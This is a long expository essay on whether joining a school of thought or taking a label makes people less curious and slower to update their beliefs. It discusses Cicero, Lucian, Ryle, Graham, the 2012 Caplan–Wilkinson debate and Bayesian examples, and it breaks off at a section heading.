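# Intellectual labels and their costs: does joining a school of thought make people less curious and slower to change their minds?

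## What it means to adopt a label, and what would count as a cost

A school of thought is a named set of claims or methods that people can adopt as a whole. Stoics believe that a good life depends on one's own judgment and conduct and hardly at all on fortune. Keynesian economists think governments can shorten recessions by spending more. Utilitarians judge an action by its effect on everyone's well-being, and libertarians want the state to do little beyond protecting people and their property. A school's name becomes a label when someone applies it to a person, as in "she's a Keynesian."

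Complaints about such labels are old. The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero objected that most people join a school before they can judge which one is best, and the programmer and investor Paul Graham warned against taking on labels in a 2009 essay. Part of the dispute is about values, but much of it is about the factual question of whether people who take a label become less curious and slower to change their minds than they would otherwise have been. The main difficulty is knowing how they would otherwise have been, because people who join a school already differ from people who don't in what they believe, what they have read and whom they trust.

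### Describing, declaring and being named

Someone who says "most of my views are close to the Stoics'" is describing her opinions, and she can drop the description if they change. Someone who says "I am a Stoic" is declaring membership. Other people can also apply a label, with or without the person's consent. An economist whom critics call a neoliberal may never have called herself one. In that case, the label is most likely to harm the thinking of her listeners, who may dismiss her argument about rent control because they consider her a neoliberal.

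People who declare membership of a school often also identify with it, meaning that they treat membership as part of who they are, so a criticism of the school feels like a criticism of themselves. But people can do one without the other. For example, some Americans register with a political party only to vote in its primary.

Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Hanna, gave up meat in the same year for the same reasons. Both think factory farming is cruel and are fairly sure that a meatless diet doesn't harm their health. Ruth calls herself a vegetarian, goes to a monthly vegetarian dinner and has vegetarian friends. Hanna just says that she doesn't eat meat. They both read an article saying that people who eat no meat break more bones. It gives them the same reason to reconsider their diets, but Ruth may also take it as a remark about people like her. Critics of labels predict that Ruth will judge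 the article more harshly than Hanna will.

Surveys show that people's labels often don't match what they believe or do. In a 2007 survey of more than 35,000 American adults, 5% did not believe in God or a universal spirit, and only 24% of those nonbelievers called themselves atheists (Pew Research Center, 2009). Conversely, in a 2024 Pew report, 22% of self-described atheists said they believed in some higher power or spiritual force, though almost none believed in the God of the Bible. Half of the self-reported vegetarians in *The Netherlands Cohort Study* reported eating meat, in amounts similar to people who ate it one day a week.

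Researchers who want to study the label therefore have to ask about it separately. *Differences among feminist and non-feminist women on weight bias internalization* (2023) asked participants whether they agreed with three basic feminist beliefs, such as equal pay for the same work, and then whether they considered themselves feminists. The answers can differ considerably. Future teachers surveyed for *The rise of antifeminist perspectives among future educators* (2025) rated their support for equality between women and men at 4.83 out of 5 on average, and their identification as feminists at 3.96. In *A Multiple Identity Approach to Gender* (2017), the label women chose for themselves did not reliably predict their attitudes on gender issues, but only 5% chose "feminist", so the study could have detected only a large difference between that group and the others.

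### Four claims that can be true or false separately

The case against labels usually arrives as a single complaint. It contains at least four claims:

1. Labels lead to substitution: people accept or reject a claim because of the school it belongs to, without examining the claim.
2. Identification distorts the weighing of evidence.
3. Labels reduce curiosity, meaning the willingness to seek out information, including unwelcome information. Researchers measure it by what people choose to read, ask or keep working on.
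4. Labels are useful mainly as shorthand, a quick way to tell others roughly what someone thinks.

People can substitute a source cue, which is information about who holds a claim, for their own examination of the claim without feeling any loyalty to the source. A voter who knows nothing about interest rates does this when she adopts the view of economists she trusts, and she may well do better that way than by guessing. The habit counts as a cost when the cue is a poor guide, or when someone had the time and knowledge to examine the claim but didn't because they had seen who held it.

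Distorted weighing can occur even in someone who never substitutes. A utilitarian might read every paper against utilitarianism in full and find a flaw in each, because he looks harder for flaws there than in papers he likes. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes this mechanism, proposed by psychologists, in which people accept welcome information quickly and examine unwelcome information much more closely.

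He is also, by any ordinary measure, curious about the other side. A meta-analysis that Hutmacher and colleagues review found that people generally prefer information that agrees with them, though the results varied considerably between studies. Some people seek out opposing material to learn how their opponents think or to explain it away. So what someone reads is weak evidence of how open-minded they are unless we also know what they do with it.

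The word "mainly" makes the claim about shorthand a comparison. The claim could be false because labels are bad shorthand, or because schools give their members something more valuable, such as company, shared methods or a sensible division of labour. Even if a label is excellent shorthand, it might still do all the damage its critics allege.

### How far evidence should move a belief

To say that someone changes her mind too slowly, one needs an idea of the right speed. Probability theory supplies a rule for updating, that is, for changing how strongly one believes something in response to evidence:

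posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely the person thought the claim was before she saw the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it measures how far the evidence should move her. The posterior odds express how likely she thinks the claim is after taking the evidence into account.

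Suppose a Keynesian is 80% sure of one of her school's tenets, which means odds of 4 to 1 in its favor. She then meets evidence that is eight times as likely if the tenet is false as if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 1/8. Multiplying her odds by 1/8 gives 1 to 2, so her confidence should fall to 33%. Now suppose that loyalty leads her to treat the same evidence as only twice as likely if the tenet is false. Her odds then fall only to 2 to 1, or 67%. She has moved in the right direction and can sincerely say that she took the evidence into account, but she still thinks the tenet is probably true when she should think it is probably false.

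This shortfall makes the loyal member slower to change her mind. To cut her odds to an eighth, she needs three independent findings that each halve them, while a fair-minded member needs only one finding. If loyalty made her give the evidence no weight (a likelihood ratio of 1), no number of findings would change her odds.

People who barely change their minds in response to new evidence aren't necessarily loyal to a school. An outsider may already be 99% sure of one of the school's tenets, perhaps because he has read a great deal about it. He will also barely change his mind, even though he gives the new evidence its full weight.

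| Person | Belief before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio used | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, weighing fairly | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1/8 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Member, discounting out of loyalty | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Outsider with a strong prior belief | 99% | 99 to 1 | 1/8 | about 12 to 1 | 93% |

The outsider drops six points and the loyal member drops thirteen, so anyone who judged them by how much they moved would mistakenly call the outsider stubborn instead of the loyal member.

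Groups can mislead an observer in the same way. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016) imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study on whether humans are the main cause of global warming. All six agree that the study's result is three times as likely if humans are the main cause as it is if they are not. One Republican, who had put the probability that humans are the main cause at 1%, raises it to 3%. The other two had already taken the study into account, so they rightly keep their estimates. The study is new to the three Democrats, who all raise theirs. The Democrats' average rises from 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%. The parties end up further apart after reading the same study, although no one was biased.

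### Motivated reasoning and the tie to a group

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. A strong prior belief affects the prior odds in Bayes' rule, but the person can still weigh new evidence fairly. Motivated reasoning distorts a person's estimate of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. On Kahan's account, this happens unconsciously, so a loyal Keynesian who dismissed an unwelcome study for its small sample would not feel that she was cheating.

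Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning aimed at protecting a person's standing in a group or their tie to it. Kahan's 2017 paper *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* describes the observable pattern, in which people selectively credit and dismiss evidence in line with the beliefs that prevail in their group.

Confirmation bias looks almost the same from outside as identity-protective cognition. A person with confirmation bias judges evidence by whether it fits what she already believes, which she can do without any tie to a group. Someone convinced that humans are not warming the climate may infer, when a national academy of scientists disagrees, that its members lack expertise. Kahan separates the two biases by their causes. In identity-protective cognition, a person's tie to a group shapes both her prior belief and the weight she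 gives new evidence. If something changes what the group has at stake but not the person's prior belief, a loyal member should start to read the evidence differently, while someone with only confirmation bias should read it as before.

One reason loyalty might have this effect is that people can lose more by being disloyal than by being wrong. Kahan points out that an ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change make no meaningful difference to the climate but may matter a good deal to her friends, so she can benefit from beliefs that show allegiance. The same reasoning applies to intellectual schools, though less evenly. A student's opinion of Keynes will not alter the national budget, but it may affect who invites her to a conference. An investor who trades on her economic views loses money when she is wrong, so loyalty would probably distort her judgment less.

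Hutmacher and colleagues think the best single predictor of motivated reasoning may be how central a belief is to a person's sense of who she is. Someone might dislike the news that coffee is unhealthy more because she sees herself as a coffee drinker than because it spoils her next cup. If they are right, Ruth is at greater risk than Hanna. They say this needs more research, since something like motivated reasoning also appears in abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity. They also describe limits on motivated reasoning. People want to appear objective, even to themselves, so they need a respectable reason for the conclusion they favour, and some research suggests that enough contrary evidence eventually makes them give way. These limits are more consistent with a member discounting contrary evidence than ignoring it.

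### The test

For each piece of evidence about labels, the question is whether the label itself changes how people weigh or seek evidence when prior belief is held fixed.

Few studies meet that standard easily. Two fair-minded people can weigh the same report differently because one trusts its source more, so "prior belief" has to include beliefs about which sources are reliable. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, concluded that the findings on climate opinion are equally consistent with motivated reasoning and with a public that wants to be accurate but disagrees about which evidence is credible. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued more broadly that the standard study designs often undermine conclusions about cause. Even Kahan's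 much-cited work on how numerate people read politically charged figures, such as those on gun control, is disputed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that the effect involves no motivated reasoning.

Researchers have found ways around part of the problem. One is to measure what people want separately from what they believe. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, did this in four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results, and their judgments served as a benchmark for the others. Preferences and prior beliefs each biased judgment independently. Another way is to assign allegiance at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which Tyler Hubeny and colleagues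 put Americans on a "Team Spain" or a "Team Greece". Random assignment also deals with differences in temperament, such as the possibility that people who enjoy calling themselves Stoics were more argumentative to begin with. Its weakness is that joining a team for an experiment is very different from belonging to a school of thought for twenty years.

Holding prior belief fixed can also hide a cost. Suppose two people start at even odds on some tenet and over the years read the same four studies, two that should double the odds and two that should halve them. A fair reader ends where she began, at 50%, while a loyal reader who ignores the two unwelcome studies ends at 4 to 1, or 80%, where the Keynesian in the worked example started. If a researcher took that 80% as given and found the loyal reader's next judgment perfectly fair, he would report that her label had no cost. Hutmacher and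 colleagues raise the same difficulty when they note that weighing new evidence against old is rational only if the person acquired the old evidence rationally. A short experiment that finds no effect therefore can't rule out that loyalty biased the person's beliefs years earlier.

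## The argument against joining a school, and the case for it

In Cicero's Rome, a young man who wanted to learn philosophy usually went to the lectures of a Stoic, an Epicurean or a Peripatetic (a follower of Aristotle), and often stayed with that school for life. Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue from the 40s BC about whether anyone can know anything for certain, contains a short argument that almost everyone who joins a school this way does it badly.

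### Choosing before one can judge

Cicero's first objection is that people join a school when they are young and know nothing about the subject, either because a friend steered them or because the first lecturer they heard impressed them. In H. Rackham's 1933 translation, they then cling "as to a rock" to whatever theory the weather has carried them to.

A student might answer that he has found a wise teacher and trusts him to judge the doctrines. Cicero replies that it seems to take a wise man to decide who is wise, and a beginner isn't one. Later in the dialogue, Cicero makes the same point about someone who is just about to become wise, since he still won't be wise when he picks a system.

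Cicero then grants, for the sake of argument, that beginners could recognize a wise teacher. But he says they could do so only after hearing all the other schools, and in practice they decide after hearing one.

These objections concern how people join a school, but Cicero also comments on why they stay. He says most people would rather go wrong and defend "tooth and nail" a system they have grown fond of than drop their obstinacy and look for the most consistent doctrine. This is an early version of the claim that identifying with a school distorts how people weigh evidence. Cicero presents it as an observation and doesn't argue for it.

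His objections to how people join a school hold up well when put in terms of probability. Suppose ten schools contradict one another, and a student becomes a Stoic only because his friend is one. He would have been just as likely to become a Stoic if Stoicism were false as if it were true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so his being a Stoic should not raise anyone's confidence in Stoicism, including his own.

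But people can go on learning after they join. A woman who grew up a Stoic and then spent thirty years reading Epicurus and Aristotle may have excellent reasons for staying, even if her reasons for joining were poor. Only the remark about fondness could still apply to her, because if she read Epicurus mainly to refute him, her reading may have done little to correct her views.

About two centuries later, the satirist Lucian calculated in his dialogue *Hermotimus* how long it would take to study every school. His character Lycinus allows twenty years for each of ten schools, or two hundred years in total. This is a low estimate by the standard of his friend Hermotimus, who has said that forty years are barely enough for the Stoic Chrysippus.

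Hermotimus objects that nobody drinks a whole cask to find out whether the wine is good. Lucian has Lycinus answer that wine is the same throughout, but a philosophy is more like a cask filled with layers of different seeds. A buyer who takes a handful of wheat from the top learns nothing about the peas further down.

That answer goes too far, because the parts of a philosophy often depend on one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Cicero*, Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, argued that people can attain knowledge because nature is providential and would not have given them a desire for knowledge without the means to satisfy it. Someone who finds the argument for providence weak therefore has less reason to accept the Stoic theory of knowledge.

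Lycinus also sets a very high standard by looking for the best philosophy of all. A person who only wants a decent one to start from can stop looking much sooner, and she has to live by something in the meantime. His last point, that every school may be wrong, is harder to answer. If ten people guess how many beans a man is holding, all ten may be wrong. Someone who joins one of ten schools at random can't count on even a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one.

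### The skeptics had a school too

Cicero himself belonged to a school. After studying with Stoics, Epicureans and a Peripatetic, he chose the skeptical Academy, a later form of the school that Plato founded, whose members argued for and against every position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that membership committed him to no doctrine. He only had to accept whichever view seemed best supported after he had heard both sides, and he could change his mind whenever he heard better arguments. The physician Galen went further. He studied under teachers from several of the medical sects of his day but joined none. Explore Galen's *Galen's Medical Education* quotes him as saying that his practice was "to hear and judge them all," and his judgments were often harsh.

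The main speaker on the other side of Cicero's dialogue is the Roman general Lucullus, who reports the arguments of Antiochus, a philosopher who had left the skeptical Academy. Antiochus thought that the skeptics did have a doctrine, that nothing can be known for certain, and that they should admit they held it firmly because their whole system depended on it. Cicero replies that he only finds it probable, as he does other things. The skeptics also said that they kept their opinions to themselves so that listeners would follow reason instead of authority. Lucullus doubts that people joined the Academy for its arguments, and asks who would have accepted such perverse views if Arcesilas and Carneades, two of its heads, had been less eloquent.

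Lucullus also argues for firm commitment. He says a good man will endure torture rather than break a promise, and that nobody would do that for something that might be false. Cicero answers that people go to sea, sow crops, marry and have children on the basis of probability alone.

Cicero's answer works for sowing crops but less well for a man under torture, who has a strong motive to talk himself out of his belief that promises matter and whose judgment is at its worst. He may do better if he settled the question beforehand and refuses to reopen it. This is an advantage of belonging to a school that teaches people how to live, as Stoicism did. It's much less of an advantage in economics, where refusing to reopen a question mostly means missing new data.

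Cicero did not always allow others the freedom he valued for himself. He says that Antiochus studied the skeptics' doctrine for longer than anyone and then attacked it in old age, and that this inconsistency diminishes his authority. He also repeats gossip that Antiochus hoped to have followers called Antiochians. Part of the complaint is fair, since Cicero also says that Antiochus had found no new argument and only repeated what the Stoics had always said. But a younger philosopher who read this would have learned that people who change schools lose some of their reputation, which gives members a reason to stay that is unrelated to fondness for a doctrine.

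### Ryle's dilemma

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *Taking Sides in Philosophy* (1937), argued that philosophers should not belong to schools. He was willing to admit that he probably had an "ism" himself, but considered it a weakness to apologize for, like astigmatism.

Ryle's main argument starts from how schools get their names. Nobody names a doctrine until someone contests it, and those who think it false usually name it first. Anyone who belongs to a named school therefore holds a disputed position. Ryle asks what it could mean to hold such a position.

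If the arguments for a doctrine are sound and the arguments against it are fallacious, everyone who can think straight will accept it, and there will be no school to join. For example, mathematicians have proved that squaring the circle is impossible. Some people still try, but those who accept the proof haven't formed a school.

If the arguments against the doctrine have some force, it is irrational to hold it without doubt. A philosopher should welcome whatever is valid in the arguments on both sides. Once she has, the only reason left for believing the rest of the doctrine is that she likes it.

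Ryle also complained that the questions that divide schools tend to be narrow and technical. The underlying disagreement between monists and their opponents, for example, was about whether a thing's relations to other things are part of its nature. Ryle found the question interesting, but he would have been uneasy telling a pupil that it was one of the fundamental problems of philosophy. He also saw philosophy as a kind of discovery, in which taking sides makes no more sense than explorers forming parties for and against Tibet.

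Ryle thought that when a philosopher makes something clear, educated people absorb it and forget it was ever disputed. He thought people call themselves a philosopher's followers only on the points that philosopher failed to settle. If that's right, an "ism" is a biased sample of a thinker's ideas, because it leaves out the best ones, which educated people already accept.

Ryle thought that hostile critics were the best testers of an argument and that unanimity among philosophers would be unhealthy. But he objected to people attacking an argument because it was "Monistic" instead of asking whether it was valid.

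### A thesis held at 70%

The dilemma leaves out people who are fairly confident. Nadia, a philosopher, has studied the main argument for utilitarianism and thinks it is 70% likely to be sound. She has doubts, so her belief isn't blind faith. Her colleague Tom has read the same papers but thinks the argument is only 40% likely to be sound, because he gives more weight to an objection she thinks can be answered. Neither is foolish, and a department of people like them would contain two camps of competent philosophers.

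Ryle holds, "dogmatically" by his own account, that a philosophical argument either proves its conclusion or doesn't, and is never merely probable. But he also says that most philosophical arguments are too difficult for anyone to be sure about, even on the fiftieth examination, and that an argument can *probably* be conclusive. Nadia's 70% is compatible with this view because it is her confidence that the argument works. In economics and medicine the dilemma is weaker still, because researchers there argue from data that make their conclusions only more or less likely.

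The dilemma therefore does not show that members of a school must be irrational. Nadia still has two difficulties if she wants to call herself a utilitarian.

One is that a school is a package. Ryle notes that people treat a philosophy as something to adopt or discard as a whole. Utilitarianism includes the claims that only well-being matters in itself, that everyone's counts equally and that it can be added up across people. Suppose that it consists of five such claims, that Nadia is 70% sure of each, and that they are independent of one another. Then the probability that all five are true is

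0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. If the claims support one another the figure will be higher, but it can't be more than 70%. Unless they are closely linked, Nadia should expect the package to be wrong somewhere. She may still think that it is the best package on offer, which is a good reason to work with it and a poor reason to defend all of it.

Her other difficulty is that at 70% she is close to changing her mind. Her odds are 7 to 3. If she meets an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, they fall to 7 to 12, or 37%, and she should immediately stop calling herself a utilitarian. If she would find that embarrassing, or if her friends and her job depend on her being one, she may be tempted to decide that the objection isn't so strong. So her position is reasonable as long as she can give up the label when her odds change. Ryle's logic doesn't show whether people can do that,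 because it is a question about psychology.

### What a follower could be

Ryle also asks what people mean when they say with pride that they follow Kant or Hegel. They can't mean that they believe everything Kant wrote and nothing anyone else wrote. Nobody can remember all of Kant, and the best philosophers reject views they once held. Other philosophers also contradict one another, so nobody could disbelieve them all. Someone who was merely inclined to believe whatever he read in Kant would only be parroting him.

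Every philosopher has produced some bad arguments, and none has produced all the good ones. This rules out a more flattering explanation of why someone follows Kant, that he has examined the arguments and found Kant's valid and everyone else's invalid. An honest student would have to say that he follows Aristotle in arguments A, D and F, Berkeley in W, Y and Z, and Russell and Kant on various other points. Ryle calls this student, who is nobody's disciple, almost a philosopher.

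Ryle suggests that followers really believe their philosophy is on the right track as a whole, whatever its faults in detail, because its principles are sound. On this view, members of rival schools have gone wrong in principle, however clever they are. Ryle thinks this is a bad mistake, because the principles need arguments too, and anyone can inspect those arguments. A member who cared whether the arguments worked would seek out his opponents, since they would test the arguments hardest. But Ryle says schools generally ignore the case against them.

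Outside philosophy, people can reasonably believe that a school is on the right track as a whole. A doctor may have good evidence for a tradition of research because its treatments have worked, even if she has checked few of its arguments. She is then right to shrug off a flaw in one paper. But a doctor whose tradition has a poor record can shrug off flaws in the same way and may feel just as justified.

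### What Ryle concedes

At the end of his paper, Ryle lists some points in favor of schools. Partisans have zeal and team spirit, which by luck they sometimes apply to a real problem. Teachers can get young people to philosophize by encouraging them to beat the Rationalists, although Ryle thinks this mostly produces philosophy fit for examinations. "Ism" labels are useful for insults, sympathy and admitting one's own biases, and he would keep them for "gossip and confession."

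His other concessions are more substantial. Philosophers need technical terms, but these can hide mistakes. When rival schools develop separate vocabularies, a critic of the other school has to translate its terms into his own, which often clears up confusion on both sides.

Believers also help explore a theory. Much of philosophy consists of working out what would follow if a theory were true, and a firm believer may keep going after a neutral colleague has lost interest. If willingness to keep working on an idea counts as curiosity, Ryle concedes here that an unjustified belief can make someone more curious, at least about her own side's ideas.

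Finally, some schools share a method and leave their members free to disagree about conclusions. Ryle thinks a new method is among the biggest discoveries a philosopher can make. He adds that whether the method is good is open to argument, so a school that claims to have the only true method is in the same position as one that claims to have the true principles.

Most of these benefits go to people other than the member. Someone who spends ten years tracing the consequences of a false theory may help her colleagues greatly by showing them where it leads, but she has believed something false all that time. Stubborn schools can therefore help a whole field while making their members' own judgment worse. The clearest exception is a shared method, such as the one Cicero got from the Academy, which can help the person who learns it.

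### Keeping one's identity small

In *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), Paul Graham made a charge like Ryle's against people in general. He asked why online discussions of politics and religion are so useless. Some political questions have definite answers, such as how much a policy will cost, but people argue about those just as badly, so Graham rejects the explanation that the discussions are useless because the questions have no definite answers.

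His own explanation is that politics and religion become part of people's identity. If some of the people discussing a battle come from the countries that fought it, the discussion will probably turn into a political argument. A Bronze Age battle is a safer topic, because nobody today would know which side to be on. Programmers quarrel about programming languages because many of them identify with the one they use, even though some languages are surely better than others.

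Graham concludes that people should let as few things into their identity as possible. He writes that "the more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you." He thinks being tolerant of others isn't enough, and that it's better not to label yourself at all.

The evidence for this is thin. People on online forums argue in front of an audience, and Graham himself says the topics that attract the most comments are those where people need only strong convictions to join in. Their arguments there don't show how well a libertarian thinks when she reads a report on rent control alone. Graham also writes that people can never argue fruitfully about something that is part of their identity because they are partisan "by definition," which makes the claim untestable. He then extends the claim from identity to labels without explaining why, although people can use a label without identifying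 with it.

In a footnote he makes an exception for "scientist," which he says is a harmless label because it commits a person only to following the evidence. He compares it to a sign in a cupboard saying that the cupboard must be kept empty. Cicero could have defended calling himself an Academic in the same way.

The exception for "scientist" is a problem for the theory. If identifying with a label does the damage, a person who is proud to be a scientist should think badly about anything that reflects on scientists, such as whether most published findings are reliable. If she thinks well about that because "scientist" commits her to no doctrine, then the damage comes from what a label commits people to believe. In that case, what each label commits someone to matters much more than how many labels she has.

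### The quarrel of 2012

In 2012, three American writers argued about joining a school of thought and put half-joking numbers on it. The numbers began with a talk on a different subject, *Be suspicious of simple stories*, by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen (2009) told his audience to imagine losing ten or more IQ points every time they told a story of good against evil. He allowed that some conflicts really are like that, but thought people tell such stories too often.

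According to a transcript of the talk, Cowen also said that people who are agnostic about religion or politics may feel so reasonable that they allow themselves to be dogmatic about everything else. Some of the most trustworthy thinkers, he said, are absurdly stubborn about one subject, which uses up their stubbornness and leaves them open-minded about the rest. He offered this as an impression, without data. If he is right, a person who follows Graham's advice and gives up a label may become dogmatic about something else.

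Will Wilkinson, a writer who had worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, refused the label "libertarian". In *Do Political Labels Make You Stupid?*, Zack Beauchamp (2012) quotes him as saying that he did so partly because he wasn't one, but mostly because he suspected that accepting any such label would lower his IQ by about 15 points.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Cowen's, replied in *Do Labels and Good-versus-Evil Stories Drain IQ?*, a post on Econlib. He listed more than twenty labels he accepts, including libertarian, pacifist, atheist and moral realist, and wrote that if the IQ losses from each label added up, he would have almost no intelligence left.

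Caplan's main argument is that a label's effect on thinking depends on its content. In his view, "Leninist," "creationist" and "astrologer" make people think worse, while "Darwinian," "behavioral economist" and "astronomer" make them think better. He accepts that labels can blind people to evidence, and he thinks people should try to correct for that. But he also argues that someone who stays neutral about everything has little to teach anyone, and that intellectual progress happens only when somebody finds good reasons to adopt an ism.

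Caplan's examples don't separate the label from the belief. A Darwinian understands animals better than a creationist does because natural selection is true. Caplan doesn't compare two biologists who are equally sure of natural selection, only one of whom calls herself a Darwinian, which is the comparison needed to isolate the label's effect. "Darwinian" is also an unusually safe label, because biologists no longer seriously dispute the theory.

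The advice to choose a label with good content is also hard to follow in practice. Leninists, for example, thought they had followed it. Cicero raised the same difficulty about choosing a wise teacher. Caplan nearly admits the problem in a second Econlib post, where he says that people who choose well join a "Coalition of the Insightful" and that there is no recipe for telling it apart from other coalitions.

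Wilkinson answered on Big Think that he was mainly objecting to political labels. He was happy to call himself an Iowan, or a compatibilist (someone who thinks that free will is compatible with determinism). He argued that politics is different because it is a conflict between coalitions, so a political label puts a person on a team whether she likes it or not. Once she has labeled herself, others feel free to treat her accordingly, and Wilkinson believes that how people react to others' expectations shapes them to a large extent.

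Caplan replied that religion is just as bad, and that hardly anyone forms coalitions over the foundations of ethics because hardly anyone cares about the subject. Those who do care, he said, get emotional and seek out people who agree with them, and he had seen such coalitions fight. If he is right, Wilkinson's compatibilism may be harmless only because few people have heard of it, and it would be riskier in a philosophy department.

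### Whether refusing labels is itself a label

Caplan also said that Wilkinson did have a label, "label-avoidism." In a third Econlib post, he quoted the blogger Adam Ozimek, who developed the point. Ozimek argued that a writer who says he belongs to no party leads readers to expect unusual opinions. He had come to expect Wilkinson to boldly reject a libertarian position every so often, and he thought this expectation could bias a writer as much as a party's could. Ozimek felt more pressure to be idiosyncratic than to be libertarian. Calling himself a libertarian and a neoliberal helped, because readers then expected roughly the views he already held.

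This is a good objection to people who make a point of having no label, since they can be as proud of their independence as party members are of their party. It doesn't apply to someone who just never uses a label, such as a woman who doesn't eat meat and has never thought about whether she is a vegetarian. She isn't avoiding the label in any sense that could bias her.

In the same post Caplan suggested that Wilkinson spend less time preaching against labels and more time offering bets to overconfident people who use them. Since they say they know and he says he doesn't, they should give him odds of at least 2 to 1. Someone who gives those odds risks $2 to win $1, so she breaks even if she is right two times in three. A libertarian who is 90% sure that a minimum wage increase will reduce employment should expect to gain 70 cents. If she is only 60% sure, she should expect to lose 20 cents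 and may turn down the bet. Offering a bet would help to show whether she is as confident as she sounds, though not whether her label made her so confident.

### What the testimony is worth

Both men cited their own experience as evidence. Caplan said he owed his life's work to his labels and stories. He said he would never have thought of his book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* without his "libertarian goggles," and could not have written his essay "Why I Am Not an Austrian Economist" if he hadn't once belonged to that school.

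Wilkinson had the opposite experience. He had felt no open pressure at Cato until the weeks before he left, but almost immediately after leaving he found it easier to see merit in arguments against libertarianism. He attributed much of this to money, because at some level he had known that his livelihood depended on staying broadly libertarian. As that pressure lifted, he felt less attached to the label, which made him even less defensive. He concluded that he had been failing to challenge bad arguments from his own side.

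Testimony like this is useful for learning how a label might affect someone. Wilkinson describes a plausible sequence, from salary to attachment to defensiveness, that a researcher could test. Caplan's account makes it plausible that a label can direct curiosity by suggesting questions nobody else is asking. If each man is right about himself, his story is also a counterexample to the most sweeping claims on the other side.

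He may well not be. Caplan can't observe the career he would have had with the same beliefs and no label, and it might have included a better book. Wilkinson's employer, income, attachment and perhaps opinions all changed at about the same time. Law & Liberty's *Will Wilkinson* quotes another statement, in which he gave up the word "libertarian" because most people took it to mean things he didn't believe. He thought, for instance, that taxation is often necessary and legitimate. Someone whose opinions have moved that far will find anti-libertarian arguments more convincing whatever he calls himself.

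People are also bad at detecting their own bias. If motivated reasoning is unconscious, as Kahan holds, Caplan's confidence in his labels is weak evidence that they are harmless. Likewise, Wilkinson was publicly committed by 2012 to the view that labels make people stupid, which gave him a motive to believe he thought better without one.

He took it as a good sign that he had become confused, and that his confidence in many of his political beliefs was drifting down to just above 50%, which he thought was about right. That is an improvement only if the evidence on those questions is that evenly balanced. If the evidence justified 80% confidence in some of those beliefs, he had gone from being too confident in them to not being confident enough.

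A reader of Caplan's first post asked whether anyone had run a randomized trial measuring people's IQ before and after they adopted labels. IQ would have been the wrong thing to measure, because the IQ figures were a metaphor for bias. But by assigning labels at random, researchers could have separated the labels' effect from that of a new job or a change of opinion, which neither man could do by looking back on his own life.

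## Labels as shorthand: what a name tells a listener and what it does not

Ryle would have kept "ism" words for gossip and confession. In both, one word lets a listener guess many of a person's opinions without asking about each. Most critics of labels accept this use. But the listener has learned only what the person probably thinks, and can easily mistake this for evidence about whether those opinions are true.

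### One word, many guesses

Suppose Marcus is about to meet Nadia, the philosopher who gave the main argument for utilitarianism a 70% chance of being sound. He wonders whether she thinks people should break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good than keeping it. About 30% of the philosophers he knows think so, and he puts the chance at 30%. Then a friend says, "She's a utilitarian." About 90% of the utilitarians he knows hold this view, so he raises his estimate to 90%. The friend's remark was strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 21, since it moved his odds from 3:7 to 9:1.

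Marcus also thinks the utilitarian view of promises is 40% likely to be true, and learning that Nadia is a utilitarian should not change that estimate. He already knew that utilitarians existed and roughly what they thought, and he would be just as likely to meet one whether they were right or wrong about promises, so the likelihood ratio for this question is 1. If he knew Nadia to be an unusually good judge of such arguments, her agreement would be some evidence for the view, but that evidence would come from her skill, and he would have it even if he had never heard the label.

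A label modestly reduces how much Nadia has to explain. If it lets Marcus guess her answers to ten yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, he will get nine right on average. Without it, he could have guessed that she agreed with the majority of philosophers on each question, and if each majority were 70%, he would have averaged seven.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied this kind of predictability in the 1960s and called it "constraint," meaning how well one could predict a person's other attitudes after learning one of them (Coppock and Green, 2022). He found only weak correlations between people's survey answers on different policy topics. He also doubted that logic held most sets of opinions together, remarking that "few belief systems of any range" depend on it (quoted in Caracas Chronicles, *Philip Converse*, 2007). If he was right, a label can be a good guide to someone's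 opinions even when no argument connects them.

### Emerson's preacher

In *Self-Reliance* (1841), the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote, "If I know your sect, I anticipate your argument." He imagined a preacher who announces a sermon on the usefulness of one of his church's institutions. Emerson calls him a "retained attorney" acting like a judge, and knows in advance that he will say nothing new because he has promised himself to look at only one side.

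Predictability alone isn't a fault. Anyone can predict what a doctor will say about smoking, but she would say something else if the studies had come out differently. Emerson's preacher would defend the institution whether or not it was useful, so his congregation should not treat his endorsement as evidence of its usefulness.

The preacher can still make a sound argument, as a hired lawyer can, and listeners can check it, as a jury does. Emerson doesn't allow for this when he calls conformists "false in all particulars" and says that even their two "is not the real two." That is unfair to them, and a listener who believed it would stop paying attention and miss the preacher's occasional good point.

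Emerson also saw that we feel pressure to act as others predict, because they can judge us only by our past acts and we are reluctant to disappoint them. Wilkinson and Ozimek both described something similar in 2012. A label may therefore be accurate partly because people live up to it.

### Why a busy voter can rely on a label

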